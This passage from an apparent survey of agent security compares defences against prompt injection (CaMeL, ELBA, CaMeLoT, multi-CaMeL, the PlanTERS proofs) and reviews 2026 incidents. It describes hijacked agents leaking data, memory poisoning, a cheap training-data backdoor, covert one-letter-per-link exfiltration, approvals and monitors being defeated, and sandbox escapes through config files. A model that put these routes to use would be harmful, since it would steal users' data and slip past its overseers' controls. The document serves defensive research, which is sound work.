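Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, to avoid both problems. It rehearses its program on made-up data, where errors reveal nothing, and runs it on the user's real accounts only once it works. Randori is written in their LLMbda language, which tracks labels everywhere, including in the retry loop. They proved that hidden data can influence what an observer sees only by affecting whether a run finishes. Let μ and ν be the distributions of visible results in two runs that differ only in hidden data, and let div be the probability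 that a run does not finish. Then the statistical distance between them, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all visible results, satisfies

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If the runs fail to finish 4% and 6% of the time, for example, this distance is at most 0.05.

The proof is machine-checked and covers both integrity and secrecy, but only for programs that never endorse untrusted data. Randori's planner may endorse data in advance, which let attacks succeed in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, the planner had endorsed the file's contents, and the attacker had replaced them with a different payment request. When Garby and colleagues turned endorsement off, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind.

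### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Narisetty and colleagues report that in its designers' evaluation with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. They also report that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Two outside it did. One was another payment file, and in the other the agent only quoted a hotel review containing the text the benchmark's scoring looked for.

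Later tests by other teams found much lower completion rates when the policies were enforced. The table combines Garby and colleagues' banking results with the Slack results from *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026). None of these tests included an attacker.

| Setting and model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, policies enforced | Competing system, policies enforced |
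|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 75% (Randori) |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% | 65% (Randori) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.7 | 71% | 24% | 48% (ELBA) |
| Slack, Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 29% | 43% (ELBA) |
| Slack, GPT-5.4 | 81% | 24% | 48% (ELBA) |
| Slack, Claude Sonnet 5 | 62% | 19% | 38% (ELBA) |

The samples are small, with 16 banking tasks and 21 Slack tasks, but a third team, Nikolaou and colleagues, got similar results. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and policies on, CaMeL completed 6 of the banking tasks and 6 of the Slack tasks. It did much better on office work, completing 28 of 40 tasks.

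These results are hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 77%. If CaMeL completes 6 banking tasks and 6 Slack tasks, a perfect score on the other 60 tasks would give it only 72 out of 97, or 74%. The headline figure therefore probably comes from a more permissive setup, in which case it doesn't show how useful CaMeL is when its policies block every call they should. However, these later tests counted a blocked call as a failure, whereas a real product could ask the user and then continue.

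The competing systems did better partly because their rules differ. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. Without endorsement, its completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%, still well above CaMeL's.

ELBA, built by Zhou and colleagues, drops the fixed plan. Its agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject a program that breaks certain rules before any of it runs. The agent can write more code in response to a result, but reading untrusted data restricts what the later code can do, as in the softer version of Biba's rules. ELBA's policies differ from CaMeL's too, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap comes from dropping the plan. ELBA also took about three times as long to run, because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

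All 105 Slack attacks failed against both systems, even without policies, so the standard test could not show which was safer. Zhou and colleagues then simulated a model that always obeys the attacker by changing ELBA so that any sub-agent that read an injection received the attacker's text as its task. Without policies, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of 2,940 attacked runs led to a security violation, and the agents completed between 40% and 48% of the users' tasks.

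This is a much better test of the premise than an ordinary benchmark, because its result does not depend on how well a particular model resists attacks. Zhou and colleagues did not run it on CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues argue that CaMeL and similar defences still need an independent test against attackers who know the design.

### Checking every path before the program runs

Other software can also inspect a complete plan. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they cannot express a rule about the order of several calls or require that something eventually happens. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the whole program against such rules before any tool runs.

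It translates the program into a finite-state machine, in which each state is a point in the program and each transition is a possible next step. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a machine, then tests the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues write them in a temporal logic, where AG means "at every point on every path" and AF means "eventually, on every path". For an agent that handles security alerts, two of the rules are, in simplified form:

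AG(isolate a computer ⇒ a person has approved it)

AG(open a ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate the ticket))

The second kind of rule matters because a policy that can only block calls does not help against attacks that make an agent leave something out. For example, an attacker who has broken into a computer would want the agent to dismiss the alert as a false alarm and do nothing.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the test shows what the logic adds but doesn't measure how often real plans are unsafe. CaMeLoT also reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as checks made before the program runs. Most of the others depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently open a shared file, so CaMeL still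 has to check those as the program runs.

This kind of check can limit branch steering, because a rule that holds on every path also holds on whichever path the attacker chooses. It also allows safer retries. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a path that breaks it, and the privileged model uses that path to repair the plan. The agent has read nothing yet, so the feedback can't carry an attacker's text or reveal anything about Alice's data. The checker assumes that loops could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

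### Several agents working together

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent read a database in which an attacker had planted text, and the coordinator put a summary of the result into its instruction to a third agent, which sends messages. The first two agents followed their plans exactly, but the third treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore read the attacker's text and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

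They call this boundary laundering because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. They also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for any tool's result and ask for it to be used in a later call.

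Multi-CaMeL gives each agent two input channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the names of the data values but not their contents, and the values keep their capabilities when they pass between agents.

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% depends on how readily these models followed the benchmark's attacks, and GPT-5.5 never followed one, even without protection. If the receiving model always followed its instructions, laundering would succeed whenever an instruction contained the attacker's text. Multi-CaMeL still relies on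 CaMeL's interpreter, so untrusted text could enter the instruction channel if the interpreter misses a dependency.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. None of these tests used policies, so the results don't include any losses from blocked calls.

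### Can open-ended tasks be planned in advance?

Supporters of CaMeL accept the lower completion rates above in return for a security guarantee. Willison argues that a defence which stops 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss in completed tasks to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

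Critics think the loss of usefulness is far greater for the work people actually want done. Li and Wen point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan based on what it finds, so a defence can score well by following its first plan rigidly. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require such changes. For example, a website may ask for a one-time code that arrives by email, or a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first.

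CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Undefended agents completed 53% with GPT-4o, 52% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10% with Llama 3.3 70B. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but an agent that accomplishes nothing would get the same score. DRIFT, which plans first but can revise its plan while working, completed between 12% and 37% of the tasks, and up to 5.9% of attacks on it succeeded.

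The zero probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A program can include a branch for a login page or an emailed code if the privileged model anticipates it. CaMeL also needs descriptions of tool outputs and a set of policies for each new environment, and some of the failures may come from not having them. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because of the work the policies would take. Li and Wen also told every agent to finish without asking for confirmation, so CaMeL could not ask the user to approve a blocked call, as it usually would.

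The underlying criticism is still sound. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Some tasks needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. A stronger model can foresee more of these steps, but no model can plan for instructions that exist only in a file it hasn't opened. Zhou and colleagues conclude that strictly separating code from data is unnecessarily restrictive, and that rules on what an agent may do after reading can give the same protection.

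Better planning also weakens the guarantee somewhat. A program that handles more situations has more branches, and each branch that depends on untrusted text gives an attacker another choice. The program for Alice's calendar assistant has one branch, and she can decide in advance whether she minds a stranger triggering it. A program for "sort out my travel problems" might have hundreds, including ones for cancellations and payments, and somebody would have to write policies that make each one acceptable.

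## A machine-checked proof for a model that obeys the attacker: PlanTERS

CaMeL was published without a proof that its interpreter tracks every dependency. In November 2026, Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey published PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), a framework for proving that an agent with a fixed plan does not leak data through prompt injection. The attacker in these proofs chooses how the model follows instructions, so the results do not depend on how well any model resists injection.

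Dongol used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to help write about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Isabelle can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions. Most of the reasons for caution concern whether the definitions describe a real agent, which Isabelle can't confirm.

### Why noninterference is too strict

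Noninterference is the classical definition of a program keeping a secret. It requires that if two runs differ only in their secrets, an outside observer sees the same thing in both. Alice's first assistant should meet this standard, since summarising an email gives it no reason to reveal her account number to anyone.

Alice's calendar assistant cannot satisfy noninterference. Suppose Alice is free on Tuesday in one run and busy in the other, and a stranger sends the same genuine meeting request both times. The stranger receives two different calendars, which is what Alice intended but violates noninterference.

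The usual fix is a declassification policy, a list of what the program may release, which somebody has to write for each task. Garby and colleagues keep noninterference as their standard but allow explicit exceptions. They proved that an exception about whether data is trusted leaves the guarantee about secrets intact. The programmer still has to decide where the exceptions go.

It is also too strict to call an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction. An injected request for the calendar would then count as a leak, even though a genuine meeting request gets the same answer.

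### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Relative security compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model reads untrusted content as data but never obeys it. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead, discarding the results if the guess was wrong. Traces still remain in its cache, and Spectre attacks recover secrets from them. Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) asked in *Relative Security* whether running ahead adds leaks that the program does not have when it runs in order. PlanTERS replaces the processor that runs ahead with a model that may obey an attacker, and it builds on an Isabelle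 library also called *Relative Security*.

Each run tr of an agent has three sequences attached to it:

- Sec(tr) is the list of secrets, meaning the values the plan reads from trusted sources, such as Alice's account number.
- Act(tr) is the list of attacker actions, meaning the untrusted texts the agent reads.
- Obs(tr) is the list of observations, meaning the calls the monitor allows on tools whose effects the attacker can see.

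Two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂), written leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂), if

Sec(tr₁) = σ₁, Sec(tr₂) = σ₂, Act(tr₁) = Act(tr₂) and Obs(tr₁) ≠ Obs(tr₂).

The attacker did the same thing both times and saw something different. Derrick and colleagues stress that the attacker's actions must be the same, because otherwise the difference in what it saw might come from those actions and reveal nothing about the secrets.

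Now let O be the real agent and V the reference agent. O is relatively secure if, for all runs tr₁ and tr₂ of O and all secrets σ₁ and σ₂,

leak(tr₁, tr₂, σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ V has runs v₁ and v₂ with leak(v₁, v₂, σ₁, σ₂),

where v₁ starts with the same memory and trusted inputs as tr₁, and v₂ with the same as tr₂.

The attacker's texts in v₁ and v₂ must match each other but may differ from those in tr₁ and tr₂. This is why the calendar assistant passes. When an injected email makes the assistant send the calendar, the reference agent in the matching runs reads a genuine meeting request instead and reveals the same difference between the two calendars.

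The assistant fails if it also holds a password reset code and the injection gets that sent too, because no email makes the reference agent send the code. The unprotected summariser fails for the same reason. Given two different account numbers, the hijacked model requests two different addresses on the attacker's server, while the reference agent requests nothing in either case.

Relative security also extends the reference agent's limits to the real agent. For example, if the reference agent reveals nothing beyond Alice's free hours, neither does a relatively secure real agent. A developer can therefore check what the plan reveals without considering injection, and claim the same limit for the product.

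### What the attacker controls

In the basic version of PlanTERS, the attacker chooses a parser and an oracle. The parser determines which texts the model treats as instructions and which tool call each one specifies. The oracle determines the steps at which the model obeys them. The arguments of an injected call can depend on everything in the agent's memory, including the secrets.

Marking untrusted text, as spotlighting does, gives no protection against such an attacker. If the marking never turns two different texts into the same marked text, then for any parser of the original text, there is another parser that reads the marked text in exactly the same way.

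This attacker is weaker than one who can make the model pursue any goal. Each obeyed instruction produces a single tool call, and the oracle is a schedule fixed in advance, so whether the model obeys can't depend on a secret it has read. The model also does its ordinary work honestly. This last restriction matters most, because a hijacked model could otherwise put the account number in a reply it was already drafting, without making an extra call. Dongol treats that case separately, with different results.

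### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule in the monitor that takes certain tools away from the agent when it reads untrusted content. The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever the oracle, under these conditions:

1. Every tool that an injected instruction can call is behind the fence.
2. The monitor removes those tools at the first untrusted read.
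3. No later trusted input gives any of them back.
4. Each injection is a single call.

The theorem applies to an "event-level" attacker, who sees the content and order of the messages they receive but not the timing. Dongol notes that this kind of fence is equivalent to FIDES's trusted-action policy with one label for the whole context.

The table traces Alice's summary task with and without a fence on the fetch tool.

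| Step | No fence | Fence | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number | Looks up the account number |
| 2 | Reads the attacker's email | Reads the email and loses the fetch tool | Reads the email |
| 3 | Requests the attacker's page, with the number in the address | Tries the same request, and the monitor denies it | Waits |
| 4 | Writes the summary | Writes the summary | Writes the summary |
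| Attacker sees | The account number | Nothing | Nothing |

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent as they run side by side under identical monitors. While the real agent follows the plan, the reference agent takes the same steps and gets the same answers. The real agent can leave the plan only by obeying something it has read, and by then the fenced tools are no longer available. The monitor denies the off-plan call without changing its own state, and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait until the real one returns to the plan.

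Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker texts and observations. If two runs of the real agent leak something, the matching runs leak it too.

This gives a stronger result for the fenced summariser, which satisfies noninterference against an event-level attacker even though its model obeys the email. Its plan makes no call that the attacker can see, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and neither does the real one.

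The verdict does not measure how much usefulness an agent loses to a fence, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. The calendar assistant would still pass with a fence on the email tool, even though it could never reply to anyone. An agent whose monitor denies every call would also pass. Developers have to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

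An assistant that handles one email after another also needs its tools back eventually. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can obey that email and leak the next secret. Dongol proves that returning the tools only at the start of a fresh session is safe, provided the model does not go on obeying injected instructions forever.

### Fences, budgets and approvals

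Dongol tested the definition on 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on a further assumption, such as what the attacker can see. Most of the secure verdicts cover only the injection in the example, so they are little evidence of how well a type of defence works in general. The leak verdicts are more useful to a developer because each comes with a concrete test, consisting of two secrets, one malicious text and the observation that distinguishes the secrets.

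Three of the agents differ only in where the plan locks the email tool:

| Agent | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, lock | The injection can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle fence | Read email, lock, read secret | The injection can send whatever was already in memory |
| Early fence | Lock, read email | Secure for every single-call injection |

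The middle fence fails, even though the agent locks the tool before looking up anything private, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session. Programmers who protect code against Spectre put fences as late as possible to keep the program fast. They can do that because the leaking instruction is already in the code, at a known place. An injection, however, adds its own call, which the model may make at any time after reading the email.

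A budget on an action stops an attacker only if the plan uses it up before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, one agent is allowed to send a single email per run, and its plan is to email the calendar after reading the stranger's request. The hijacked model sends the reset code in that one email instead, and the monitor then blocks the calendar. If the plan emails the calendar first, no injected email can go out because the agent has already sent the one it is allowed.

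Approvals can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the assistant sends it. If her approval applies to the tool, it permits the next outgoing email, whatever that email contains. A hijacked model can therefore email her private data to the attacker before sending the reply. That email uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice approved.

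If her approval applies to the exact call, the monitor permits only the message she saw, though a hijacked model can send it early. As long as the model doesn't obey the attacker forever, every approved reply eventually goes out. This is much better than a fence, because the assistant can still write to people after reading their emails.

An attacker who can time the replies can still learn a little about the private data. The injected call succeeds only if the private data is identical to the approved reply, and the reply is then sent one step early. An account number will almost never match a reply, so Alice can probably ignore this leak. It could matter if the private value is something like "yes" or "no".

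### Leaks through the plan's own messages

In one of Dongol's dual-LLM agents, the plan is to have the quarantined model write a reply based on a stranger's email and Alice's private notes, and then to send the reply. A hijacked model quotes the notes in the reply.

Tags like CaMeL's prevent this because the reply inherits the notes' private tag, so the monitor blocks it. The agent is then secure whatever the quarantined model does, but the monitor also blocks every legitimate reply, because those use the notes too.

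Tags that follow only copied data miss another kind of leak. Suppose the plan asks the quarantined model a question about the notes and the email, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither digit is private, so both pass the check, but a hijacked model can choose between them based on what the notes contain. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy, the property that FIDES enforces, but fails relative security. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to close this channel, but PlanTERS does not yet model that mode.

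The same problem arises without a quarantined model if an injection can do more than make one call. Dongol also models injections that run a short program inside the agent. In one example, the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email back to its author. The injected program makes no call but replaces the stored email with the secret. The plan then sends the secret to the email's author, using a tool the fence had to leave available.

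The fence works again if it covers reads as well as calls and the agent discards everything an injected program writes. But the agent can't discard the model's writing when the model's job is to draft the reply. If we assume that hijacking always succeeds, the fence theorem therefore supports a claim about secrets only when nothing the model produces after reading a stranger's text goes into an outgoing call or decides whether the plan makes one. Alice's summariser meets this condition, unlike an assistant that answers her clients.

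### What the deployment has to guarantee

The theorems apply to a product only if its software meets seven assumptions. All seven concern the harness, the tools and the screen, so engineers can check them without predicting the model's behaviour.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary code runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change a step | The model redirects a planned email |
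| Complete mediation | Every call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, one at a time | The agent has a browser the monitor does not control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The harness loads an email before asking |
| Silent denials | A blocked call has no effect the attacker can see | An error message shows which call the monitor blocked |
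| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Alice's screen loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | A saved note carries an instruction into the next session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to sources the plan trusts | Alice's calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

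The need for denials to be silent is easy to overlook, because a blocked call looks like a success for the defence. In one example, a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injected email makes the model try it. The attacker cannot see the tool and learns nothing if the refusal is silent, but learns the setting if the refusal appears in a public log.

Complete mediation requires care in a harness that issues several tool calls at once, because the monitor has to consider them in some order. The assumption that each session starts fresh has already failed in practice. In 2024, the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT stored an instruction in long-term memory, which then loaded into every later conversation. A monitor would restore the guarantee if it treated the memory as untrusted and restricted the image and memory tools whenever the memory loaded.

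PlanTERS doesn't prove that a given product meets these assumptions, so a developer using it has to show by other means that the product's harness behaves like the one in the proof. Garby and colleagues come closer to proving this, because the interpreter in their Lean proofs is also the program that calls the model.

### What falls outside the proof

Dongol excludes side channels, multi-agent systems, probabilities, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine the attacker runs. The framework also excludes any agent whose model picks each call after seeing the previous result, because such an agent has no plan to give to a reference agent for comparison. CaMeL completed none of Li and Wen's open-ended tasks, most of which need such an agent.

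The event-level comparison can miss a leak in the number of messages. Suppose a monitor lets the agent fetch one newsletter page and blocks everything else. An injection tells the agent to request the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1. An observer who sees the newsletter request learns the bit, but the definition compares only runs with the same number of visible calls between reads, so it never compares these two runs. The more detailed "step-level" comparison detects the leak. The fence theorem does not have this gap, because the partner run in its proof makes the same visible calls.

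Removing a tool can also make a passing agent fail. If a plan emails a secret to someone, an injection that sends that person the same secret through a web request reveals nothing new, so the agent passes. Without the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the same web request counts as a leak. A developer who tightens a policy therefore has to repeat the proof, even though the agent can do less.

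### Hijacks that leak nothing

If a hijacked model deletes Alice's files or pays a stranger a fixed sum, the attacker may learn nothing secret, and relative security has nothing to object to. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a follow-up from the same month, adds a property for such cases. Write TE(tr) for the trusted inputs and effects of a run, such as payments and sent messages, in the order they occur. The agent has relative integrity if, for every run tr in which something other than the trusted inputs can change what the agent does,

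the reference agent has a run v with TE(v) = TE(tr),

starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The untrusted text in v may be different.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the model obeys any instructions in the invoice. If it follows an instruction to send an extra £1,000 to Mallory, the agent fails, because no invoice can make the reference agent pay twice. It also fails if it follows an instruction to delete Bob's email. But it passes if it follows an instruction to pay Mallory instead of Bob, because an invoice with Mallory's name in the payee field would have made the reference agent do the same.

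Alice would still lose her money, because the plan pays whoever the invoice names. She has to fix the plan itself, for instance by allowing payments only to billers she already uses. This stops payments to strangers but not a second payment to one of those billers. Dongol extends the theorem to fences, so a fence also gives relative integrity, but a fence on the payment tool would block the legitimate bill too.

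Several agents that passed the leak test fail this one. An assistant that answers every email with Alice's calendar can be made to send it twice. This reveals nothing new, but the reference agent never does it. An agent restricted to one web page can be made to fetch that page when nobody asked for it.

### How much one message can reveal

Relative security limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose the plan reads a guess from a stranger and replies whether it matches Alice's four-digit PIN, and an injection makes the real agent send the PIN itself. The real agent still satisfies relative security, because an attacker can already distinguish any two PINs through the reference agent. To tell 1234 from 5678, for example, the attacker guesses 1234 and sees whether the reply is yes or no. But a wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 possible PINs, while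 the real agent's message reveals the whole PIN.

The loophole is that the reference agent may use a different guess for each pair of PINs. Uniform relative security closes it by requiring a fixed function α, independent of the secrets, that turns the attacker's texts in the real runs into the texts for the reference runs. The reference agent gives the same answer for any two PINs that differ from the guess α produces, so the PIN agent fails the uniform version. Agents covered by the fence theorem also satisfy the uniform version, because their partner runs use the attacker's texts unchanged. The loophole matters for agents that are meant to release private data to the right person.

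In Dongol's version of a support-desk example, a quarantined model receives the correct credential and a customer's email, and checks whether the email contains the credential. If the model outputs yes, the plan sends the order details. An attacker claims in an email to have been verified already, and the model outputs yes. This passes both relative security and relative integrity because an honest customer with the right credential gets the same reply, even though the attacker can use the same email to get any customer's order details.

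Records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts with secret access codes, show that real models fail in this way. One short input opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. Players had tried the input on 77 working defences, and Dongol selected these 43 because it worked on them.

The follow-up's strongest property, relative robustness, requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The support desk has this property exactly when the model never accepts the same email for two different valid credentials. No developer can guarantee that about a model that may be hijacked. The developer can fix this by having the model extract the credential from the email and having ordinary code compare it with the correct one. A hijacked model can still extract the wrong text, but it is never given the correct credential,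 so it would have to guess.

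## Hijacked agents in real products in 2026

In July 2026, several security teams published attacks on agents already in use. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days and argued that they all expose the same flaw. One team used a browser extension to start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Another showed that a single email could rewrite an agent's memory. A third planted a cheap backdoor in a model's weights. The fourth found that connectors, which link assistants to services such as email and calendars, often change after they go live.

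All four are demonstrations or measurements by researchers, not records of real harm. They have less in common than Constantin suggests, because only the email attack clearly involves a hijacked model.

### Requests the user never made

The Claude for Chrome extension works in a browser where the user is already signed in to their accounts. In April, the security firm LayerX found that another extension could send it any instruction, because Claude for Chrome trusted any code running on Anthropic's website. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

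The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that this did not fix the flaw. The security firm Manifold could still start the nine tasks from another extension, because Claude for Chrome treated a script's click as the user's. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, their latest Google document and their calendar.

The attacker needs an extension that is installed in the victim's browser and has access to Anthropic's website. By default, the user must also click an approval box before Claude reads anything, but if "Act without asking" is on, the task runs silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

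Manifold showed that it could start the tasks, and The Hacker News describes no way for the mailbox's contents to reach the attacker. But an attacker might also email the user an ordinary prompt injection, then use the forged click to make Claude open that email.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it because the company was already tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's report. Anthropic said that problem was still awaiting a complete fix. The vulnerable code was unchanged in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had not released a patch a week later, although Manifold says one line of code would reject forged clicks. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described further attacks through extensions, and Claude in Chrome was again among the targets.

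Manifold classes the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but the fault was in the extension rather than the model. The extension was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It sent the model a standard task and presented it as the user's request, so even a model with perfect principal loyalty would have carried it out. The flaw could be exploited whichever Claude model the user had selected.

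Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT, called AgentForger. If an employee clicked a phishing link, ChatGPT's Agent Builder created a new agent that the attacker controlled. The agent inherited access to every service the employee had connected, which could include email, cloud storage and Slack. It could steal data, collect login codes and impersonate the employee long after the click. According to SecurityWeek, the agent received instructions and returned results by email.

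OpenAI learned of AgentForger on 4 June and fixed it by 8 June. Anthropic had gone at least 54 days without fixing the forged click. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because AgentForger needed only one click from the victim, while the forged click needed a malicious extension and, by default, the user's approval. But users who had turned approvals off were exposed throughout.

### Memory, connectors and weights

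*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a memory attack called GhostWriter. An agent reads the attacker's text in a tool result and saves it to memory, and the text takes effect later, when the user is doing something else. The researchers tried it on five agents and four models. Their defence uses a policy to limit what an agent may save and screens what it retrieves. They report that it greatly reduced the attack's success while keeping the agents useful.

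The attack breaks the assumption that a new session starts free of untrusted text, which Dongol's proofs also require. The defence offers little protection if a model decides what to save, because that model can be hijacked too. A fixed rule against saving untrusted text is safer, but it also stops the assistant from remembering a new address that a client sends by email.

Memory also gives a hijacked agent more to leak. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a demonstration in which Claude revealed personal details from its memory one letter at a time, through its choice of which web links to follow. With 26 links, each request can carry one letter (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits), so a ten-letter surname takes ten requests. None of these requests contains private text, so a monitor that searches each address for the user's name would find nothing. FIDES's permitted-flow policy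 would block every link, including harmless ones, once the model had read private memories.

Connectors raise a different problem because they can change after a company approves them. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors on Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June. In that time, 931 of them (37%) changed, for example in their capabilities or permissions. Their developers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. The model reads these descriptions, and they affect when it calls a tool.

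A company using ten connectors picked at random would have had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one change in those six weeks. PromptArmor was measuring changes rather than attacks, and most of the changes were probably routine improvements. But a malicious developer, or someone who had broken into an honest developer's account, could use the same update process to give the model instructions. Most of the designs in the earlier sections would treat those instructions as trusted, because tool descriptions go to the planner.

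ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) reports that the researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten malicious training examples, for under $100, to make an open-weight model run an attacker's code. This backdoor falls outside the premise because the attacker changes the model's weights. It still matters for separation and fixed plans, because a backdoored planner could misuse its tools before reading any untrusted content, while everything was still labelled "trusted".

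### Unchecked actions and misleading approvals

In August, Zenity demonstrated full hijackings of five AI browsers. CTech reports that a malicious email caused Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker and compromise accounts including Slack. In Perplexity's Comet browser, a calendar invitation let the attacker reach local files and the user's password manager and steal credentials.

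Notebookcheck adds that the researchers defeated the mode in which Claude asks before acting, so users have less reason to rely on it than its name suggests. That mode is also the main protection against Manifold's forged click.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why agents are hard to secure in browsers. An ordinary browser follows the same-origin policy, which keeps a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. An agent's tools carry data across that boundary, because the agent can read a hostile page and then act on the user's email. A developer could restore the boundary by giving each website its own session, but the agent could then no longer do tasks that many people want it for, such as taking a date from an email and using it to book a flight.

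Zenity's Stav Cohen advises users to assume that their agent will be hijacked and to remove its access to everything it doesn't need. Notebookcheck interprets this as keeping the agent out of the user's main mailbox and cloud services. Zenity sells protection for agents and had just announced $125 million in new funding, so it gains from alarming people, but its advice follows from that assumption and users can adopt it without buying anything. The drawback is that an agent with no access to the user's mail is much less useful.

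Researchers at the security firm Intezer found that hidden text on a web page could make Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, rewrite its own configuration and run an attacker-controlled program with the developer's privileges. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

To a monitor, changing a settings file can look like any other edit, although this one determined what the agent could do next. A review of seven sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, also listed by Adversa AI, found the same pattern. The agents usually wrote files inside the sandbox that trusted programs outside it later ran, rather than breaking out directly. A rule against writing to such files would have prevented this if the developer had known which files to protect.

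Approval boxes can also mislead users. Adversa AI found that an attacker could push the dangerous part of an installation request out of sight in Cursor's confirmation box. A developer who clicked to review a colleague's code and then approved the request would run the attacker's program outside any sandbox. The attack still worked in a recent version of Cursor. Approving an exact call does well in Dongol's proofs, but it is of little use if the person sees only part of the call.

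The table matches each case to the assumption that failed. The last two columns are untested judgements based on how each design works.

| Case | Assumption that failed | What would have stopped it | Cost to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | A click comes from the user | Limited tools, by removing the three tasks that read accounts. Separation and labels would accept the task as the user's | Three ready-made tasks |
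| AgentForger | The user asked for the new agent | Limited tools, by starting each new agent with no connected accounts | Users reconnect accounts for every agent |
| GhostWriter | A new session holds nothing from an attacker | Labels saved with each memory | The agent has to ask before acting on much of what it remembers |
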